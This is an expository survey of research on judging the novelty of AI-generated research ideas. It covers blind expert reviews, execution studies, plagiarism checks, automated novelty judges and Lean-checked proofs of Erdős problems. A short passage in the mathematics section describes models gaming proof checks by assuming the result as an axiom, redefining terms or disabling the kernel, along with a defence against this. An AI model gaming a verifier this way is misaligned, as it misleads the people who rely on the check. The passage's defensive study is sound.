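Peer review provides a baseline for how experts judge human research. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference in Leike's argument, twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. In 2021, they disagreed on 23 percent of 882 papers. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

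Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later followed up on the papers and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but did to some extent among rejected ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and reviewers score a paper's soundness and clarity as well as its originality. The finding still matters to someone looking for insights, who needs to recognise the best work.

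The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers favour or penalise novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers at a medical school each score 15 of 150 short research proposals, with the authors' names hidden. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more flaws.

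By contrast, Teplitskiy and colleagues found in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022) that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. Among about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including *Cell*, the acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Editors contributed to this gap by favouring novel papers even among those with equally good reviews. Manuscripts that were conventional in most of their sources also did better.

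*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) found that highly novel research articles from 2001 were more likely to be among the most cited over 15 years, but not over the first three. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A panel's rating of a new idea, or an early citation count, can therefore be too low even when nobody has made an obvious mistake.

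All three studies measured novelty by unusual combinations, but they defined these differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of medical subject terms that had never appeared together in earlier literature. Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Teplitskiy and colleagues used pairs of journals that are cited together less often than chance would predict, even if earlier papers had cited them together. A paper could easily count as novel by the last measure but not by the other two.

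The studies probably disagree partly because they used different measures, but their reviewers were also judging different things. A proposal for an unusual combination may fail, so a low score can reflect doubt about whether it will work. A finished manuscript already has results, and its authors have chosen a journal they think will want it. Because the studies differ in both what they measured and what reviewers judged, they can't show how much each difference matters. Together they are therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers in general like or dislike new ideas.

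These measures also don't establish that an idea is historically new. Teplitskiy's measure is based on the mix of journals a paper cites, so a paper that unknowingly repeated Alon's clique proof would count as novel if that mix were unusual, and a new proof with an ordinary reference list would not.

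## Blind expert reviews of AI research ideas, before and after execution

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had specialists review research proposals without knowing which came from people and which from a language model. The specialists rated the model's proposals as more novel. The same team later had other researchers carry out 43 of the proposals, and the model's lead disappeared.

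### How people and the model produced their proposals

The proposals were all in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They concerned prompting, which means finding better ways to word or structure requests to a language model, and covered seven topics, including mathematics, coding and social bias. Si and colleagues chose prompting because such projects are cheap enough for others to carry out later.

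The human proposals came from 49 NLP researchers, mostly doctoral students, who each wrote one. They had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it. Each earned $300, and the writers of the five best-rated proposals earned another $1,000. But 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked their idea in about the top 43 percent of those they had worked on before, so theproposals represent their ordinary ideas rather than their best.

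The model was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, a program built around it searched for related papers and had the model write 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. The model then ranked proposals by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues took the top few on each topic, matching the number people wrote. Si also picked a second set of 49 by hand, including 17 from the first set.

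People and the model wrote their proposals using the same template. A model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the model's proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Length may still have given the model an advantage, because its proposals averaged nearly 1,200 words and the human ones about 900. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares models' proposals with published papers, tests more directly whether reviewers can recognise the source, by having them guess it for the documents they rate.

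### Higher ratings for novelty

The 298 reviews came from 79 researchers, who spent about half an hour on each. Nearly all of them had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Two to four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

The human proposals averaged 4.84 for novelty, the model's top-ranked proposals 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The model's lead was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one observation. The model's proposals also scored higher for excitement, though less consistently. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall scores were almost the same for the human proposals (4.68) and the model's top-ranked ones (4.85).

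The model's 49 proposals came from about 28,000 short ideas, while each person submitted only one. The comparison is fair for judging what such a system can deliver, but it does not show that the model's typical idea is more novel than a researcher's.

It is unclear how much the selection helped. The researchers tested the model's ranking method on the quarter of proposals that reviewers rated highest and the quarter they rated lowest. It sorted them correctly only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Si's own selection raised the novelty score only slightly. The short time people had to think of an idea may have mattered more.

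Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). In their comments, they criticised some of the model's proposals for being vague, misusing datasets or relying on unrealistic assumptions. They often found the human proposals less original but based more on what was likely to work.

One reviewer described an idea as "one that I have not heard of before", which means it was new to that reviewer (psychological novelty). Many reviewers looked further, and 80 reviews linked to earlier papers to argue that a method was not new. But a half-hour review leaves little time for a literature search, and other researchers later found plagiarism in some proposals of this kind.

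### The reliability of the ratings

Si and colleagues measured agreement by randomly splitting each proposal's reviewers into two halves, using one half to pick out the best and worst quarters of the proposals, and checking whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent and 72 percent for reviewers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2021 and ICLR 2024. Conference reviewers can see a paper's results, which probably makes it easier to agree.

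Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, calculated the reliability of the novelty ratings for the 49 human proposals and the model's 49 top-ranked ones. These had 228 ratings in all, usually two or three per proposal. Yu's team repeatedly split each proposal's ratings into two groups at random and correlated the groups' averages. The mean correlation was 0.262. Because most proposals had only two ratings, this is roughly the reliability of a single reviewer's rating. By the formula for panels of judges, the average of all of a proposal's ratings has a reliability of about

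2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) = 0.415

with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.61. The feasibility ratings were even less reliable, at 0.22 by the same formula, and the interval for that figure includes zero.

This reliability is too low to support conclusions about a single idea. The typical error in a proposal's average rating is

standard deviation of the ratings × √(1 − reliability)

The proposals' average novelty ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the typical error is about 1.1 points. Comparing two proposals combines their errors, which raises the typical error to about 1.5 points. That is twice the average difference between the human and model proposals. If one proposal scores 6.5 and another 5.5, the gap is only weak evidence that the first is more novel. The highest-rated proposals will also tend to score lower on a second review, because of regression to the mean.

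Group averages are much more trustworthy because random errors largely cancel out. Averaging across 49 proposals reduces a typical error of 1.1 points by a factor of seven, to about 0.15. People and the model could also have happened to produce unusually good or bad ideas for this study. The difference between the two groups is 0.76 points, with a standard error of about 0.27 after allowing for both sources of error. The low reliability therefore doesn't undermine the finding that experts rated the model's proposals as more novel on average.

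The reviewers may still have all made the same mistake. The model gave its ideas names such as "Empathetic Cascading Networks" and "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation", which may have made familiar methods sound new to most NLP researchers.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the model's. Each named their preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without knowing its source. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 specialists, who also did not know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

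The table compares average scores for the same ideas before and after execution. Reviewers scored "effectiveness" before execution by how well they expected the method to work, and afterwards by how well it had worked.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after | Extra fall for the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
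| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

After execution, the model's ideas scored 1.05 points lower for novelty and 1.88 lower for effectiveness, while the human ideas scored only 0.01 and 0.05 lower. The novelty score of the model's ideas fell from close to 6 to just below 5. On the form used after execution, a 6 means that an idea is probably original enough for a paper, and a 5 means that it is not.

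The extra fall in the last column is statistically significant for all four scores. This is the study's strongest result because it compares each idea's scores before and after execution, which removes much of the variation in quality between ideas.

There is much less evidence that the human ideas turned out better. They scored higher on all four measures after execution, but none of these differences is significant when each project counts once. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or models have better ideas.

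An idea's scores before execution were also a poor guide to its scores afterwards. For novelty, the correlation between the two was −0.02 among the model's ideas and −0.08 among the human ones. Other correlations ranged from −0.32, for the excitement of the model's ideas, to 0.21, for the excitement of the human ones. With so few projects, each figure could be off by about 0.4 in either direction. Unreliable ratings also limit how strong a correlation can be. If the early novelty ratings have a reliability of 0.415, the expected correlation could not exceed about 0.64 even if the later ratings contained no error. Experts may therefore predict better than these correlations suggest, but their early scores could not have been used to pick the most successful projects.

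### Why the model's scores fell

There is little sign that the researchers who carried out the model's ideas did a worse job than those who carried out the human ideas. They spent fewer hours on average (94, compared with 113), but were slightly more familiar with their topics. Reviewers found the two groups' papers almost equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average score. Reviewers rated the experiments on the model's ideas as less sound (4.73, compared with 5.38), but some of that may be due to the plans themselves, one of which called for a dataset that doesn't exist.

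In six of the model's projects, the researchers replaced an evaluation by people with a cheaper automatic one. One of these proposals had promised that native speakers would judge how well a method adapted a model's answers to different cultures. A reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Even without these six projects, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

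Reviewers may also have applied different standards before and after execution. Some reviewers of the proposals wrote that they had assumed the method would work when scoring it. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measurements. But a stricter standard for everyone would also have lowered the human ideas' scores, and only their overall score fell, by 0.63 points, while the other three did not.

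The change in standards can explain the extra fall only if it affected the model's ideas more. This could happen if reviewers judged proposals by what the ideas would achieve if they worked, which favours bold promises over modest ones. But then the reviewers overrated the model's ideas at the start, and the change in standards merely exposed the mistake.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change whether someone had the idea before. Reviewers of the finished projects spent longer on each review, about 50 minutes, and could count papers published before December 2024 as earlier work, including some that came out after the first reviews. But the same rule applied to the human ideas, whose novelty scores hardly changed. Disappointing results may also have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything about an idea, much as Hosking's crowdworkers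 found more factual errors in texts that were irrelevant to the request. The study cannot separate these possibilities.

Chance accounts for part of the fall. Before execution, the 24 model ideas that researchers carried out averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the model's top-ranked ideas. The 19 human ideas that they carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If these differences were due entirely to luck in the ratings, they would account for about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the model ideas fell further than the human ones in effectiveness. For novelty, the same calculation accounts for only about 0.1 of 1.04 points.

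Experts also find it hard to predict which methods will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 NLP researchers predicted which method in each of 45 pairs from published papers had performed better. Five of them judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 49 percent of the time. Picking the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact raised this to 60 percent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons was right on 64 percent of the same pairs. The figures are imprecise because there were only 45 pairs, and the pairs were chosen to be challenging, but the results give no reason to trust experts' predictions of effectiveness.

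Poor foresight alone would produce errors in both directions, so it can't explain why the model's ideas in particular scored lower after execution. Reviewers must also have had some bias in their favour. Wen's team found that experts often chose the more mathematically complex of two methods even when it was the worse one, and a similar mistake may have helped the model's proposals. The best-supported explanation for most of the fall is that reviewers overrated the model's ideas at the proposal stage, although neither study tested which features of the proposals caused this.

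### Comparisons with newer models

Both of Si's studies used ideas from a 2024 model, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026. The studies are therefore better evidence of how experts judge proposals than of the quality of current models' ideas.

A comparison with a newer model favoured people from the start. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used a model to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They then gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work that had most influenced each paper and had it write five questions. In 50 cases, two experts judged whether the human authors' question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing which was which.

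One expert preferred the human question in 78 percent of cases and GPT-5.5's in 14 percent. The other preferred the human question in 56 percent and GPT-5.5's in 38 percent. They called the rest ties. The two experts gave the same verdict in 60 percent of cases, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.21. Two model judges favored GPT-5.5's questions more often than either expert did, preferring them in 82 and 52 percent of the same cases. The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow, like small adjustments to one of the background papers.

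Whether experts find a model's ideas more or less original than people's seems to depend heavily on which human ideas the researchers choose. Si and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas with ideas that most of the human participants had thought of on the spot. Sinhahajari and colleagues used questions from published papers in the most cited tenth of their fields, and the experts may also have recognised some of that work. These results therefore don't show that newer models have worse ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

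Ratings of single research ideas, like ratings of single stories, can miss a lack of variety. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, using 11,683 papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of several related works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

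A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12 percent of the human ideas, compared with 47 to 64 percent of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5 percent of the human ideas and 23 to 39 percent of each model's. People more often set out to explain or measure something, or to find where a method fails.

Part of this difference may come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues told the models to identify gaps across the supplied papers, which invites the models to connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction. The researchers checked the labels against their own judgement and found high agreement, but on the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories.

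In another large study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Evans (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in their own papers. Newer models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as diverse as the human authors', while models without such reasoning tended to produce hypotheses similar to one another. This finding and the previous one can both be true, because possible answers to a given puzzle can vary widely even if a model keeps choosing the same kind of problem. Evans also found that widely used automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, so such measures can't simply replace expert reviewers.

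Researchers can also check whether ideas match the direction a field later takes. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), models' ideas covered 28.5 percent of the keywords that marked each field's frontier the following year, while human papers that built on the same earlier work covered 36.5 percent. This suggests that the models were worse at finding the directions researchers went on to pursue. It is a weak test of originality, though, because an idea that nobody else pursues the next year may be either unusually original or bad.

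Testing ideas before experts rate them avoids the main weakness of Si's first study. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, compared two ways of getting original proposals from models for scientific computing tasks. One gave the model limited information about the task, so that it would not settle on familiar methods. The other asked it to reason by analogy. Five researchers with doctoral-level training then rated 150 proposals that had all already beaten the best existing method on their task. They judged how hard it would have been to predict each one's success from earlier work.

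Raters scored the proposals for non-obviousness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which approach had produced each one. Proposals made with limited information averaged 3.64, and those made by analogy averaged 2.97. Every proposal had already worked, so untested promises could not mislead the raters. The comparison included no human proposals, so the result shows only that one way of prompting leads to less obvious ideas than another.

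The ratings also depend on what the raters know. One successful program adapted a theory of superconductivity to detect unusual entries in tables of data. A machine learning researcher who doesn't know the theory will find the program's success hard to predict, and may not know whether someone has made the same connection before. Xu and colleagues also scored originality automatically, but their score measured how rarely the models produced an idea, not whether the idea was already in the literature.

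## Literature checks on ideas that experts took to be new

The specialists in Si's study rated a model's proposals as more novel than people's, but they were not asked to establish where each idea came from. That requires a literature search, which has its own limits.

### What a failed search is worth

How far a failed search supports a claim of novelty depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the idea is already in the literature, and d the probability that the search would find it there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the idea is old is

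p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that an idea is already in the literature. If a search that would find an existing source four times in five finds nothing, that chance falls to 32 percent. If the search would find an existing source only three times in ten, the chance falls to 62 percent, and the idea is still more likely old than new.

Searches are weakest when the source uses different words from the search. A keyword search matches terms, and familiar terms probably also help a reader remember a paper. If a model has reworded an idea or taken it from another field, both the search and the reader can miss the source, as they missed some solutions to Erdős problems that were already in print. Searching again with another field's vocabulary is more useful than repeating the same terms, which will miss the same source again.

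Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, points out that the major commercial developers keep their training data private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a result was in that data, and even with access they might not recognise the result in another formulation or language. Mossel also describes how a user can make a false claim of novelty without anyone intending it, when a model reports that it could not find a result by searching and the user then declares the result new.

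Mossel wants developers to publish their training data in searchable form. That would help to show whether a model had copied a result, but it would not establish that the result was new, because the result could be in a paper outside that data. For example, GPT-5's clique proof was not new, whether or not Alon's paper was in its training data.

### Experts told to look for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to presume that research documents written by models were plagiarised and to look for the source papers. Plagiarism here includes reusing a method without credit, even when the wording is entirely new.

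The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the program from Si's study, which tells the model not to copy or build on the papers it retrieves. Twelve experts each picked three proposals from a set of five, choosing those closest to their own expertise. The other 14 documents were published examples of work by Si's system and the AI Scientist, a program that writes whole machine learning papers. The experts often spent more than an hour on a document, about twice as long as Si's reviewers.

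They scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the document's method matched an existing one step for step, a 4 meant it borrowed significantly from existing work, and a 1 meant it was completely novel. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources whether they agreed, and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36 percent) a 4 or 5, and 12 of these scores (24 percent of all documents) still stood after contact with the source authors. Only two documents got a 1. Neither the programs' own novelty checks nor earlier readers had caught the copied documents. Working alone, Gupta examined ten of the published examples and found substantial overlap with earlier papers in six, though the source authors had not yet replied. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that even experts miss copied ideas when nobody tells them to look for a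 source.

The instruction probably matters because it changes when a reviewer can stop searching. A reviewer asked to rate novelty can stop once an idea seems unfamiliar, while one asked to name a source must work out what the method does, guess what other researchers would have called it, and keep going after the first search fails. Asking for a rating makes it easy to accept old ideas as new, but asking for a source makes it easy to mistake an ordinary resemblance for copying.

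Gupta and Pruthi compare their instruction to telling programmers that some code contains bugs. The programmers will find more bugs, and others can then confirm each one. This is a good defence of the step-for-step matches, but a weaker one for a score of 4, because nearly all research borrows from earlier work and there is no test for when the borrowing becomes significant.

### Objections to the 24 percent figure

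One of the paper's peer reviewers asked how the scale related to earlier ways of measuring plagiarism of ideas. Gupta and Pruthi replied that they knew of no standard scale. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) still describes defining such plagiarism as increasingly important. People close to the cases also disagree about what counts as plagiarism. The researcher Byeongjun Park described model-written manuscripts that closely resembled Park's own methods, but not closely enough to count as plagiarism. The team behind the AI Scientist argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors also commonly make.

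This dispute matters less for novelty than for blame, because even an honest rediscovery is not historically new.

The scores are uncertain. Only one expert rated each of the 36 new proposals, so we don't know how closely two experts would have agreed. The source authors gave a second opinion, but they may have been quick to see their own work in someone else's. With only 50 documents, chance alone leaves a range of about 14 to 37 percent, and 40 of the documents came from the same program.

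A more serious weakness is that no expert searched for the sources of human proposals under the same instruction. When a peer reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract complaints of plagiarism from existing reviews of 990 human-written papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Depending on the conference, between 0.8 and 6.3 percent of the papers met the threshold of a 4. But those reviewers had not been told to look for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that reviewers miss a lot of it without that instruction. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. A fair test would mix human and model proposals and give the experts the same task and the same time for each.

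The study's dozen confirmed cases are enough to establish that experts can mistake copied ideas for new ones. The study is weak evidence that models copy more than people do, and it doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 copy.

### Whether software can find the source

No person can read the whole literature, so a program that searches it could find earlier work that reviewers don't know. To test this, Gupta and Pruthi had a program based on GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each copied the method of one known paper. They then tried to detect the copying with the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin, the literature search system OpenScholar, and models that could search a database of papers. None was accurate enough to rely on. The models could detect the copying only when they were given the source paper, so the main obstacle was finding that paper.

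A model given the relevant papers must still judge how much an idea adds to them. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tests this with RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of the machine learning conference ICLR. It includes only papers whose reviewers largely agreed on their novelty. The benchmark treats the reviewers' average rating, converted to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), as the right answer. Seven models read the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers for each of 277 ideas, then scored the idea and gave reasons.

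The models' reasons resembled the experts'. GPT-5 mentioned about 90 percent of the known elements that reviewers had pointed out and 86 percent of the new ones, and it rarely made any up. The novelty scores it gave were much less accurate. GPT-5 had the best result on the benchmark's main measure, macro-F1, but reached only 17.2 out of 100. To do well on this measure, a model must find the ideas at each of the five score levels without mislabelling others. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, and none recognised any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, which is more than the 0.86 that would result from giving every idea a 3.

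Some of these disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes, since their opinions are not a literature search. The related papers came from the authors' own citations, so any source the authors overlooked would have been missing. Even so, the result shows that sensible reasons from a model are a poor guide to whether its verdict matches that of experts.

Newer models' verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, paired ideas from top-rated ICLR 2026 papers, whose reviewers had praised their originality, with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote without access to the literature. They asked six models which idea in each pair was novel, and in one version of the question they said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Leaving this out lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage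 points, to below 50 percent, and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs.

Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the human ideas were more novel. A computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources and chose the human idea every time. The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Seeing five related abstracts helped some judges and made little difference to others. One judge had agreed with reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but dismissed it after seeing a separate paper on each concept. Another had recognised an idea as a mix of known parts, but called it novel after comparing it with the retrieved papers, treating a short failed search as evidence of novelty. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, did no better than older models that saw five abstracts.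 But the reviewers' opinions were again the standard for the human ideas, so a judge would have lost marks for finding a source the reviewers had missed.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, avoided this problem by planting the sources themselves. They had a model disguise each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four ways, from simple changes of voice to a complete restructuring. Each novelty check received a proposal and up to 20 papers, once with the original among them and once without. The researchers also tested the checks on 400 model-written ideas that did not appear in the earlier papers supplied but that people later published at least in part. The table shows how often four of the seven existing checks, and the team's own check, ClaimNov, rejected each kind of proposal.

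| Check | Disguised copy, source supplied | Disguised copy, source removed | Ideas people later published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

Si's check rejected every copied idea, but it also rejected nearly all the others, so a rejection is very weak evidence that an idea was copied. AutoResearchClaw, which compares words, never wrongly flagged an idea as a copy, but it missed most of the copies.

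ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims, searches for the closest earlier claims to each, and gives the results to a model that judges whether the proposal is new. It wrongly rejected 1.5 percent of the ideas that people later published, compared with 11.8 percent when the same model saw only the nearest abstracts. Because it judges claims separately, ClaimNov can also accept a proposal that is only partly old. Liu and colleagues added one borrowed contribution to each of 100 new ideas, and ClaimNov accepted 91 of them. However, it ranked the source of the borrowed contribution as the closest match in only 25 cases.

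These results are encouraging for comparing an idea with a short list of papers. But the source of each disguised copy was one of at most 20 papers, so the results provide little evidence about searching the whole literature, where Gupta and Pruthi's tools failed.

### Two model judges with different standards

Models that do their own literature searches can also disagree about how new an idea is. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched for earlier work on 415 small experiments that models had proposed as follow-ups to recent papers. Opus labelled 387 of the experiments as distinct from existing work and 28 as close variants. Sol labelled 298 as distinct, 115 as close variants and 2 as equivalent.

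Kanke reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.27. Kappa is a common way of correcting agreement for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "distinct" in 67 percent of cases (0.93 × 0.72) and "close variant" in 2 percent (0.07 × 0.28), so chance agreement is 69 percent. A kappa of 0.27 means that they agreed in about 77 percent of cases, which is 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 31.

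Given how often the two judges agreed, Sol must have objected to about 25 of the 28 experiments that Opus objected to, along with about 90 others. They therefore seem to have differed mainly in how strict they were or how much they found. Someone who relied on Opus would call 93 percent of the experiments new, and someone who relied on Sol would call 72 percent new. No person checked which judge was closer to the truth.

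For now, such tools are more useful for suggesting possible sources of an idea than for judging whether it is new. A person can read a suggested source and compare it with the idea, but can't check an unsupported claim that the idea is new.

### One idea from first impression to verdict

Suppose a model proposes an "answer biodiversity index" to detect when a language model is making things up. A program asks the model being tested the same question ten times, treats answers with the same meaning as one species, and measures species diversity. High diversity suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. A specialist in language models may never have heard of such an index, and a search for "biodiversity" and "language model" will probably return papers about ecology.

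To search properly, the specialist has to restate the method without the metaphor. Ecologists often measure diversity with the Shannon index, the sum of −p × ln(p) over all species, where p is each species' share of the total. If seven of the ten answers have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the index is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The formula gives 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing. Computer scientists call this formula entropy, so the specialist can now search for methods that sample several answers, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups.

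That description fits *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). One version of its method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy from the group sizes. The paper has a counterpart to each step of the index and the same purpose, so the index is not historically new.

If the proposal also asks the question in five languages before grouping the answers, that is a separate claim and needs its own search, with terms such as "multilingual" and "cross-lingual consistency". If the specialist finds nothing, they should conclude that the index is old and the use of several languages is provisionally new. They should also record the search terms and databases, so that someone who knows the idea by another name can continue the search.

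## Case reports from mathematics

A reviewer of a research proposal usually has to judge both whether it is correct and whether it is new. In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians can concentrate on whether the result is new and how much it matters. Since late 2025, they have had hundreds of results by language models to judge.

### What a proof assistant checks

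A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most popular is Lean. Its user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean became well known in 2021 after the mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to check a complicated new proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that trust in a formally checked proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

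People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. A careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false.

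Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. For example, the statement might cover only the case where n is a multiple of 4. Fermat proved that case, so a correct proof would pass every check, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the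 theorem false, but not against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, in both Lean and ordinary prose. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the two versions do not correspond. The Lean version can establish the theorem while the prose, which people read to learn why it is true, contains errors.

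Models may also look for ways around the check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a submission can assume the desired result as an axiom, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel. They guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It compiles the submission in isolation, compares its theorem with a trusted copy, and accepts the proof only if there are no extra axioms and the kernel passes every step again.

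### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, one of the two researchers behind that benchmark, runs a website that lists more than 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős. "Open" there means roughly that at least one mathematician has looked for a published solution to the problem and found none.

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used the model to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. An OpenAI executive announced the results on social media as solutions to unsolved problems, and Bloom quickly objected that they were already in the literature. People could quickly tell that the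 results weren't new because the model had supplied the sources.

By early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column. Most of this help was literature search, but Scientific American counts at least two cases in which a model produced an original, valid proof with little human input.

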